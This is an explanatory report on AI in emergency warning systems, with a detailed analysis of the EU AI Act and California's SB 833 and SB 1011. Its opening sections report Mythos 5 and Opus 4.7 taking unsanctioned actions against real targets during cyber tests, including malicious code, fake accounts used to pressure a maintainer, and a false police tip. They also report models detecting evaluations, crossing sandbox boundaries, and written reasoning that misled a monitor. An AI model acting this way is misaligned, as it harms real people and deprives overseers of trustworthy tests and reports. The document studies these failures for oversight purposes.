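Anthropic's researchers tested how Mythos 5 had weighed the signs that its surroundings were real. They showed each result the model had received during the incident, by itself, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%, described 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27%. The model could recognize the evidence, but it stopped doing so once it had a plan to carry out.

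The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. It abandoned its original route only after reading a plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet.

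A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

Telling Opus 4.7 that it had no permission restrained it more than evidence that the system was real. The model targeted the real company in 69% of unmodified replays, and adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made no meaningful difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information without changing anything. A direct instruction from the operator cut the figure to zero.

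Anthropic found no single cause. One possibility is that models train mostly in simulated environments, so they may assume a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Another is that Anthropic released a version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. Anthropic chose this version because employees found it much more usable than one trained with the exercises, although it scored slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended. The company now calls that decision a mistake.

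That decision resembles choosing an alert threshold. A vendor gives up some safety for convenience, perhaps reasonably given what it knows at the time, and the customer sees only the finished product.

### Who found the incidents, and how late

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization that tests AI models, found a separate incident in its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. It had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused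 no real-world harm.

| Incident | Who found it, and where | Delay | Who outside Anthropic could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip, 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, in its test logs, on 28 September | 72 days | The police, against their own copy of the tip |
| First three break-ins | Anthropic, in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, disclosed on 30 July | Unclear | METR, under an agreement with Anthropic; anyone, for the published Mythos 5 transcript |
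| Fourth break-in, January 2026 | Anthropic, in August, in transcripts its first scan had missed | About seven months | METR, under the same agreement |
| UK AISI incident, July 2026 | UK AISI, in its own tests | Apparently less than a month | UK AISI, which ran the tests |

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, which log everything a model received, wrote and did, so the delays came from either not checking them or checking in the wrong place. The software library removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own later scan.

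METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has unusually wide access. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, but Anthropic promised METR as much time as it needed. Los Angeles County had no comparable access when it asked Genasys about the false evacuation warning. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, and a less willing company could refuse.

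Anthropic's staff found the transcripts containing the fourth incident while they were gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

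Checking whether a search finds the known incidents again is a useful but weak test. A search with an 80% chance of catching each serious incident will find all four known ones 41% of the time (0.8⁴), while still missing a fifth of the rest on average. An auditor could test the search better by planting a few dozen artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

### Reasons written in a log

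In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures. Based on the models' written reasoning, it thought they had attacked real targets because they took them for simulations. In September it withdrew this explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims from that reasoning alone.

The FCC had a similar problem with the Hawaii officer's written statement. Investigators can at least question a model repeatedly, but Anthropic found that a model's answers changed with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers under ordinary questioning, and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

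Of these findings, this is the closest to a system playing down a danger to its overseers. Anthropic did not consider the effect large, and found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest or had tried to hide its actions. Tools that interpret the model's internal activity gave only weak signs that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) studied Mythos 5 for UK AISI in simulated copies of the institute's test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

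A model's written reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which is based on a Claude model, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated. In the research model's incident, however, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

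If an automated alerting system is built on a language model, its log should include the reasons the model wrote for its actions. An auditor should first judge the actions without reading those reasons, then treat the reasons as claims to check against other evidence. If the model wrote that a flood reading looked like a drill, the log doesn't prove that this was why it sent no warning.

### When a model suspects a test

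Operators normally run exercises to learn how a system will behave in an emergency, which works only if the system behaves the same way in an exercise as in a real emergency. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

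Considering the possibility is not the same as behaving differently because of it. But if a model does behave differently, exercises can hide almost all of its failures. Let *s* be the share of exercises in which the system suspects a test, and *b* its failure rate when it does not. If it never fails while it suspects a test, the failure rate that the operator sees is

*(1 − s) × b*.

Suppose the system suspects a test in 96% of exercises (*s*) and fails in 25% of the cases where it does not suspect one (*b*, an invented figure). The operator would then see failures in 1% of exercises, or two in 200. If the system suspected a test in only 10% of real emergencies, it would fail in 22.5% of them.

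A simulated test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be on a real system. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so they might behave better on a real system.

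Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. This advice is sensible because Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when its targets were real. But following it would not establish how well newer models would behave in reality. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. Their training may have improved, or they may have noticed the evaluation.

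An operator therefore can't correct exercise results by adding a fixed safety margin, because the true failure rate may be higher or lower than the rate during exercises. More realistic exercises would help, since inconsistent data can reveal that an event is a test. But an exercise realistic enough to fool the software may also fool the duty officer, as the drill in Hawaii did.

One way around this is to give the system real data and disconnect its output, as ShakeAlert does in live trials of new software. An agency could do the same with a language model and compare the model's proposed warnings with the ones officials sent. Such a trial would probably include few disasters, so the agency would also need to replay old ones. But the model may recognize a famous disaster from its training data, and changing the names and dates may introduce inconsistencies that reveal the test.

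### From test networks to evacuation orders

These findings apply to evacuation systems only by inference, and the inference may not hold. The break-ins happened in tests in which the models were instructed to attack something, with the usual safeguards off. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. An alerting system would have a different task and, if its vendor is careful, far fewer tools.

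The weakness also appears outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave its models simulated programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The newer models are clearly better, but an operator may keep using an older one for years.

Emergency agencies also routinely mix simulated and real threats. Suppose an agency runs a drill every month for ten years and has one real emergency in that time. A system that estimated the chance of a real emergency from frequency alone would give each event a 1 in 121 chance, or 0.8%. That is below the 2% threshold in the earlier cost-loss example, so the system would not issue a warning.

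It would not take much evidence to change that answer. If the incoming data are *k* times as likely in a real emergency as in a drill, the chance that the emergency is real becomes

*p = k / (k + 120)*.

This passes 2% once *k* reaches about 2.5, but a system that chose the more likely explanation would not send an alert until *k* passed 120. Its log would correctly record that the event was probably a drill, and the missed alert would be a design failure rather than concealment.

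A system that warned whenever *k* passed 2.5 would also send false alerts during many realistic drills. It is safer for the operator to mark every exercise with an authenticated code and have the system treat anything without the code as real. However, the code also lets the model distinguish exercises from real events, so good behavior in marked exercises is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real emergency, and the operator would still need the trials on live data.

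The false police tip suggests a different risk, because emergency services rely on the public to report smoke, flooding and gunfire, and a model with access to a web form can make up such a report. A spam filter stopped the Philadelphia tip, but one strict enough to stop every invented report would also stop some real ones.

Anthropic's simulated scenarios dealt with software and computer networks. A more direct test of the concern about evacuation systems would put a model in charge of warnings during a simulated flood and instruct it to avoid false alerts. Researchers would then compare the river readings the model received with the messages it sent to officials and residents, and count how often it left out a reading, delayed a warning or chose too low an alert level. They should run the same flood with and without signs that it is a test. They should also vary the instruction about false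 alerts, because a model that withholds a warning due to that instruction is following its operator's choice.

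## What the EU AI Act requires of emergency systems

METR could read Anthropic's transcripts only because the company agreed. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives public authorities a legal right to similar records for AI systems whose uses it lists as high-risk. Vendors and operators of these systems must also keep logs, arrange human oversight and report serious incidents. But software that only warns the public is probably not on the list, and the main duties do not begin until December 2027.

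The Act calls a vendor a "provider" and an operator a "deployer". An agency that builds its own system is both. The Act applies only to AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's preamble excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so ShakeAlert's fixed formulas would probably not count as AI in Europe.

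### Public warnings and the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders or sets priorities for dispatching them, or triages emergency patients. It does not mention public warnings or evacuation orders.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explains how the Commission reads the list. Under the draft, AI that predicts where people will need help falls under point 5(d) only if its specific purpose includes deciding when or where to send responders. The draft gives these examples, among others.

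| What the AI does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Flags life-threatening calls in a queue for a human call-taker | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and sends crews, or clearly recommends where to put them | High-risk |
| Interprets flood or wildfire risk in advance, so that commanders can position crews | Covered, but exempt as preparatory work that people check |
| Models wildfire spread, identifies flood-prone areas or monitors seismic activity, with no link to dispatch | Not covered |
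| Creates realistic floods and wildfires for training responders | Not covered |

On this reading, Google's earthquake alerts would not be high-risk. If they underestimated an earthquake in an EU country as badly as they did in Turkey, the Act's high-risk rules would not require Google to report the error. Software that creates drills would not be high-risk either, although a drill led to Hawaii's false alert.

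Evacuation software is arguably covered. The draft says that first response services may include organizations that carry out evacuations, so software that decides which streets rescue teams should evacuate first would be dispatching such a service. This reasoning does not extend to a message telling residents to leave, because the message does not dispatch a team. The draft also stresses that the list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions.

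Many products could both issue warnings and help dispatch responders. The draft treats AI components that jointly shape a decision as one system, so a flood model that feeds a high-risk dispatch tool would also be high-risk. A vendor might keep its warning software out of the high-risk category by selling it separately. Adding a human approver would not change the classification, which depends on what the vendor intends the system to do.

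The exemption for preparatory work is harder to define. People make the final decision in both wildfire examples, and the draft seems to distinguish them by how early the software gives its advice and how much that advice determines the decision. The vendor itself decides whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasons, register the system and show the assessment to authorities on request.

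Annex III also lists AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the draft, such AI qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and a national government has identified the organization using it as critical under a separate EU law. Software that controls locks based on water levels to protect roads in a flood can qualify. An evacuation message protects people rather than infrastructure, and the draft excludes systems that only provide information.

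The Act's definition of a safety component is broader than the draft's test because it includes anything meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. A water company's siren for people living below its reservoir might fit that definition. A civil protection agency's evacuation software might still not be covered, because the agency doesn't run any of the listed services.

The Commission said it would adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, but they do not appear to have been published yet. They will not be law, though national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

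### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on vendors' quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a recently updated briefing.

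If a system is already on the market on 2 December 2027 and is meant for public authorities, its vendor and operator have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Other existing systems have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

The relevant date is when the vendor supplied the first unit of that type and model. An agency could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and run it without the required logs until August 2030. The rule also gives vendors a reason not to redesign a flawed system, since a significant redesign would make the full duties apply sooner.

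The article on incident reports has a different start date, 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet, so it presumably has no effect for now.

### Logs and human oversight

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition.

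A decision not to warn might leave no record. Software could calculate the flood risk every minute but log only the warnings it sends, so a missed alert would appear as a gap in the log. An authority could argue that this breaks the requirement to log relevant events, because an investigator would need to see a risk that stayed just below the alert threshold. But the vendor initially decides which events are relevant.

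Logs can also miss what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that records of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, such a log may not show that an officer read a proposed evacuation message and closed it.

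The vendor and the operator must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's duty. Six months is short compared with the time it can take to explain what happened in a disaster. California's State Auditor published its findings on the Los Angeles fires almost 23 months after they began, and Google took about 29 months to explain its failure in Turkey. An authority could reasonably say that an emergency system's purpose requires keeping logs for years, but the Act does not set a longer minimum.

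The vendor must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it misbehaves, and override or stop it. The operator must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. Neither rule requires a person to approve each warning. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so it would not have required the second person's approval that Hawaii lacked.

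Oversight helps least when the software proposes nothing, because an officer can reject a bad message but cannot override a decision not to warn that never appears on the screen. A system that also displayed risks below the threshold would solve this. The duty to let people notice misbehavior might require such a system, though not explicitly. These rules do not themselves require a report when the software or the officer decides against a warning.

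### Reporting a missed alert

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires vendors to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) in the country where the incident happened. The general deadline is 15 days after the vendor or, in some cases, the operator becomes aware of the incident. This shortens to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

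The vendor must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A rule like this would have been useful after the false evacuation warning in Los Angeles, when Genasys changed its software within 48 hours.

An incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A missed alert can qualify whether the cause was a malfunction, a bad threshold or a deliberate choice, provided the AI system played a part. But the vendor has to judge whether there is a reasonable likelihood that an earlier warning would have prevented the harm, and it has an interest in deciding that there isn't. California's auditors did not determine whether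 earlier warnings would have saved any of the 26 people who died where alerts were late or missing.

A vendor does not have to report a missed alert that causes none of these harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. But if software fails to warn of 20 floods and only one of them does serious harm, the vendor would have to report only that missed alert, although the other 19 would reveal the pattern. Similarly, a vendor would have to report a false alert that caused a fatal crash on an evacuation route, but not one that only emptied a town for a night.

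Operators have a wider duty. If an agency has reason to think that the system may pose a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the vendor or distributor and the authority, and suspend use of the system. This could lead the agency to report the other 19 missed warnings, but only if it had noticed them.

If warning software is built on a large language model, the model's developer may also have to report serious incidents. This duty applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. It applies whether or not the finished product is high-risk. However, the developer may never learn that an agency's software failed to send a warning.

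### What authorities and residents can see

A public body must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The body must identify the groups at risk, the likely harms, the oversight arrangements and what it will do if something goes wrong, then send the results to the market surveillance authority. The assessment could reveal in advance that an agency had never considered missed warnings, but it does not record individual decisions.

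The vendor must also register the system in an EU database, and a public authority that uses the system must register that use. An authority that finds the system missing from the database may not use it. Most entries are public and include a summary of the rights assessment. Critical-infrastructure systems are listed in national registers instead. Neither kind of entry includes individual warnings.

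Market surveillance authorities have much wider access. They can demand the logs, the technical documentation and the data the vendor used to train and test the system. They can see the source code only if they need it to check compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents too, but under the 2026 amendments they must make their requests under the Act through the market surveillance authority.

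The AI Office, a new EU body, supervises vendors that built both the emergency system and the general-purpose model it runs on, with some exceptions that include critical infrastructure. It can enter business premises, question staff and order a company to keep data. An order to keep data would help if an investigation started before the six-month minimum period for keeping logs ran out.

People have the right to ask the operator of a high-risk AI system to explain the system's part in a decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A caller whose emergency the software ranked too low would have a good claim to an explanation. Someone whose whole district got no warning would have a weaker claim, because the right concerns individual decisions and that person may not know there was a decision. The explanation has to cover only the system's role and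 the main elements of the decision, so it need not include the log.

### National security and urgent use

The Act does not apply to AI used *exclusively* for military, defense or national security purposes. A missile warning center like NORAD's would be exempt. The Act would probably cover a civilian agency that warns of both missiles and tsunamis, as Hawaii's does, because its system is not used only for defense. A government could still claim the exclusion for an evacuation near a military site, and the claim would be hard to test because the authority's right to see the records depends on the Act applying.

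The Act also makes an exception for emergencies. Vendors must normally check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. For exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, an authority can allow temporary use while the checks continue. If lives are in imminent danger, civil protection agencies can start using the system without permission, then request permission during or after its use. This makes sense when a flood is rising and the checks on the only working tool are unfinished.

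If the authority then refuses permission, the agency must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. That may be a sensible penalty for face recognition, but for a warning system it could destroy the evidence of what the software recommended. The discard rule also conflicts with the duty to keep logs, and the Act does not make clear which rule takes precedence.

### Labels and deliberate deception

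An operator that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. This duty applies to public warnings, whether or not the system is high-risk. It is one of the Act's transparency rules, which have been in force since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission published guidelines on these rules in July.

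An evacuation message clearly concerns the public interest, but the operator need not label it if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The label would therefore appear mainly on messages that software sends by itself. The exception relies on the reviewer being able to catch errors, and the manager who published the wrong hurricane graphic in Alabama could not.

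The rule is stricter for realistic fake images, audio and video of real places or events, which need a label even after human review. An agency that broadcast an AI-made video of its own town flooded would have to label it, even during a drill.

Deliberately staging a threat could break a more serious rule, Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI that uses purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A fake warning that sent thousands of people onto icy roads might violate this ban. Withholding a true warning probably would not, since an official who does so is not obviously using an AI technique on anyone.

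### A late evacuation message

Suppose that at 1:00 a.m. on 4 March 2031 a regional agency's software estimates the flood risk in a riverside district at 8%. The agency has set the alert threshold at 10%, so the software proposes no message. At 1:50 the estimate passes 10% and the software proposes a message to the duty officer, who approves it at 2:00. The water arrives at 2:15, and two people drown. With a threshold of 8% and the same ten minutes for approval, residents would have had 65 minutes to leave instead of 15.

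This section assumes that the whole system is high-risk, because the same software dispatches rescue boats. If the agency and the vendor both learn of the deaths that day, the main deadlines are as follows.

| By when | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after identifying the incident | Agency | Tell the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authority |
| 14 March at the latest | Vendor | Report the deaths to the authority |
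| Within seven days of the vendor's report | Authority | Take appropriate measures |
| 4 September at the earliest | Agency and vendor | May delete the logs, if six months suits the system's purpose |

The authority must also notify the Commission immediately. After a death, the vendor must report as soon as it suspects a link to the system. Indirect causes count, so the vendor would have a weak case for not reporting on the grounds that the software did what the agency had set it to do and the river killed the two people. If the two people had escaped unhurt and the damage had been minor, there would have been no serious incident to report. The log might then have been the only record of the delay, unless the agency had concluded that the system itself posed a risk.

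The authority could ask for that log and find the 8% and 10% figures, if the vendor had designed the software to record them. It could also ask the agency why it chose 10%, but the Act doesn't clearly require the agency to have written down its reasons.

If the vendor had also built the underlying language model, its report would go to the AI Office. The office would pass the information to the authority in the country where the vendor or its representative is based, which might be Ireland even if the flood was in Slovenia. In that case, the Slovenian authority would depend on the agency's own notice, at least at first.

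The public could learn much less. Residents could read the database entry, which would show that the agency used the system. Relatives could complain to the authority and ask the agency for an explanation, though the agency might reply that it had made no decision about them individually. The incident rules do not require anyone to publish the vendor's report. The AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds a breach, makes a company's commitments binding or closes a proceeding for lack of grounds, but a report that never led to a proceeding might stay private.

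If the agency had bought separate software for the boats, the warning software would probably not have counted as high-risk under the Act. The high-risk rules would then not have required the agency or the vendor to log the delay, report the deaths or explain either.

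## California's failed bill on human approval of AI in emergency services

Under the EU's AI Act, software can send an evacuation message that no person has approved. A California bill, SB 833, would in most cases have barred state agencies from allowing this. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, and the state Senate passed it that June by 37 votes to 0. It stalled in the Assembly, where a committee held it on 13 August 2026.

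### Approving every action

AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the bill's last version. The bill would have covered state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would debilitate public health, safety or the economy. It listed 16 sectors, including emergency services and dams. Each agency would have had to designate at least one employee to run its oversight arrangements, under which a person would monitor the AI in real time and approve "any plan or action" it proposed before the agency carried it out.

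The bill covered more kinds of software than the EU's Act. It included "automated decision systems" based on statistical modeling or data analytics if their scores or recommendations assisted or replaced human judgment. A set of fixed formulas like ShakeAlert's might have qualified, although ShakeAlert belongs to a federal agency that the bill did not bind.

McNerney argued that California had no standard approach to human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, and that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), the advocacy group Oakland Privacy supported the bill because "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". The group thought the cost of a serious accident or even a near miss would far exceed the cost of oversight.

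Prior approval is a sensible protection against false alerts, but like the EU's oversight rules, it does little about warnings the software never proposes. It also delays the warnings the software does propose. In the imagined flood of 2031, approval took 40% of the time between the software's proposal and the water's arrival. SB 833 would have required that delay unless the agency used the bill's exception.

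Real-time monitoring might have helped earlier that night if the person on watch could see that the risk was just below the threshold. The bill did not specify what that person had to be able to see.

### When periodic review was enough

The exception applied if the agency's oversight staff determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. The agency then had to review the AI's actions periodically for accuracy and reliability. Some exception was necessary, since earthquake alerts leave no time for approval.

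But the bill did not define "substantially disruptive", require the agency to record its reasons, or require anyone outside the agency to agree. The employee making the decision would have worked for the agency that had to pay for the approvals. An agency short of night staff could have called approval disruptive and stopped doing it.

The bill also set no interval for the reviews. If a fault starts at a random time and the next review always finds it, the fault lasts half the interval on average. That is about 15 days with monthly reviews and six months with yearly ones, and six months could be most of a fire season.

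Human approval and periodic review catch different mistakes. An approver can stop a bad message before anyone receives it, but sees one message at a time and may have only a minute to decide. A reviewer acts after people have received the message, but can compare a year of messages and notice that one district always gets its warnings late. An alerting system that has time for approval should have both. SB 833 would have required periodic review only as a substitute for approval, and only of the AI's "actions", so reviewers might not have looked at warnings the software never proposed.

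The Senate had passed a different exception, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), which collects the bill's versions and analyses. It excused only existing automated decision systems, and only if oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilized them. No new system qualified, so a state agency could not have launched an AI earthquake warning without a person approving every alert. But an excused system needed no real-time monitoring or periodic review. The later version let many more systems skip prior approval but kept some oversight over all of them. That is probably the better design if someone outside the agency checks how the agency uses the exception.

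### The annual assessment

The bill would have required the oversight staff to assess each year whether the agency was complying, how well and how safely the AI performed, and whether the oversight arrangements needed changes. They would also have had to identify risks, including any that could cause mass casualties or more than $500,000 in property damage. This annual review was the closest thing to an audit in the bill, but the staff would have been assessing arrangements they ran themselves.

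A summary would have gone to the state's Department of Technology. The bill neither required agencies to keep logs nor gave the department power to demand them. A department official who doubted a summary could have asked questions, but the bill did not oblige the agency to answer.

The printed bill leaves unclear whether the public could have read these summaries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that they would be exempt from the California Public Records Act, and its proposed text had a sentence saying so, but the printed bill omits that sentence. Instead, it restricts what "the office" may disclose, and it defines the office as Cal OES, the state's emergency office, although the summaries go to the Department of Technology. An earlier version of the bill has an almost identical clause to protect incident reports sent to Cal OES, so the clause is probably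 left over from that version.

As printed, the bill might have let a resident get the highway department's summary under ordinary public-records law. The restriction would still have applied to Cal OES's assessments, which would be among the most useful for anyone studying public warnings. The restriction covered records that other laws already protect and records for which the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

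### Ten days of incident reporting

From 7 to 17 July 2025, the bill contained a second set of duties that would have given investigators much more information. Any entity whose conduct "could materially impact" critical infrastructure would have had to report an "AI adverse event" to Cal OES. The deadline was four hours for an ongoing urgent threat to public safety, 24 hours for a death or serious injury, 72 hours for a major disruption or data breach, and 14 days for anything else.

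The report would have had to name the vendor and the software version, describe what happened and what human oversight was in place, and give the root cause when available. The definition included any failure that required manual intervention to prevent harm. If software failed to propose an evacuation and an officer noticed in time, the agency would have had to report the failure even if everyone escaped. The EU's rules on serious incidents would not require a report in that case.

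Industry groups led by TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to the reporting duties. They argued that the state might not protect trade secrets and security details, that it could publish incidents before anyone had established the facts, and that short deadlines would distract staff from the emergency. They also complained that businesses could not tell whether the bill covered them.

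The complaint about coverage was fair, because a company that provides an agency's cloud storage could materially affect the agency's operations without knowing that an AI system had failed there. The security argument is reasonable for technical details but much weaker for the time and place of a failed warning, which residents would already know.

The reporting deadlines were less strict than they appeared, because they ran from the first business day on which the operator knew or should have known of the event. For a failure on a Saturday night, the four hours would not have started until Monday. A report needed to include only what was known or reasonably ascertainable, and Cal OES would have reported failures of its own software to itself. The penalty was at most $500 for every seven days of delay, so a company that hid an incident for a year would have owed at most about $26,000.

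McNerney agreed to remove the reporting duties at the committee's hearing on 16 July. The committee's analysis attributes the removal to "concerns", including possible conflicts with related bills that it does not name. One was presumably SB 53, which also proposed incident reports to Cal OES. The analysis says the change seemed to have eliminated the opponents' main concern. The committee approved the amended bill 15 to 0.

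Removing incident reporting also narrowed the bill to state agencies. The reporting duties had applied to "any entity", which apparently included counties, cities and vendors.

### Held without a stated reason

The official question then became the bill's cost. CSBA's *Legislature’s Appropriations Committees hold critical suspense hearings* explains that in the Assembly, a bill that would cost the state more than $150,000 goes to the appropriations committee's "suspense file". The committee decides on all the bills in the file together.

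The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 833* (2025) estimated that the bill could cost tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The Department of Technology expected to need $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that, up from the $933,000 a year it had estimated for the Senate. Cal OES expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that, including six full-time positions. CAL FIRE, the state's fire department, said it already used human oversight for its AI tools but could not say what that cost.

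Six positions would not provide much real-time monitoring. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people at 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. Cal OES may have planned for existing duty staff to do the monitoring, or to use the exception.

The total was uncertain partly because nobody knew how many systems the bill would cover. The Department of Technology had asked 204 state bodies whether they used "high-risk" automated decision systems. All 198 that replied said no, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found hard to reconcile with the widespread use of AI in state agencies. The survey used a narrower definition than SB 833, but the result shows that a state may learn little when agencies classify their own software.

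In August 2025 lawmakers postponed the decision on SB 833 until the next year, according to LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI manipulated prices*, which called the suspense process "secretive". A year later the Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill, with no apparent public reason. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) explains some amendments to bills that passed, but its entry for another held bill, on water quality, reads only "Hold in committee." Cost is a plausible reason for holding SB 833, but the analysis doesn't prove it.

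By then the bill's deadline for agencies to have their oversight in place, 1 July 2026, had also passed. The August hearings were the last chance for such bills in that legislative session, so those that failed are effectively dead, according to CSAC's *Legislative Update*. Lawmakers would have to introduce a new bill.

### Most evacuation alerts were outside it

Even if SB 833 had passed, it would have had little direct effect on evacuation orders, because counties and cities send most of them. Los Angeles County's staff wrote and sent the alerts during the January 2025 fires. If the county had replaced those staff with an AI system that ordered evacuations by itself, SB 833 would not have required anyone to approve the orders.

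State agencies use AI elsewhere in emergency work. The privacy committee's examples include camera software that spots wildfires for CAL FIRE and systems that monitor traffic and scan license plates for the California Highway Patrol, which helps coordinate evacuations. These tools may influence a warning, but none of them sends one. It is doubtful whether flagging smoke on a camera is a "plan or action" that needs approval.

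A system shared between the state and a county would have been harder to classify. Los Angeles County used the state's alerting system for about three weeks after its false warning to ten million people. If that system had contained AI, the state agency running it would probably have had to oversee it, even though county staff wrote the messages. The bill did not say how the agency and the county should divide the work.

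Starting with state agencies made some sense because the legislature could test the rules on its own departments first, and applying them to counties might have required the state to pay the counties' costs. But a bill limited to state agencies could not have helped residents find out why their county's order came late.

### A second attempt, for power and gas

McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, which covered AI in electricity and gas networks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). The first version required utilities to let qualified staff override automated decisions (Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026, *SB 1011*).

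By May the bill left most details to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private utilities. The commission would set standards by 2028, including human approval for any high-risk or safety-sensitive AI. It could request the records it needed to check compliance, and could ban an AI model that would harm safety, reliability or affordability. Community-run electricity suppliers and publicly owned utilities would adopt matching policies, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026).

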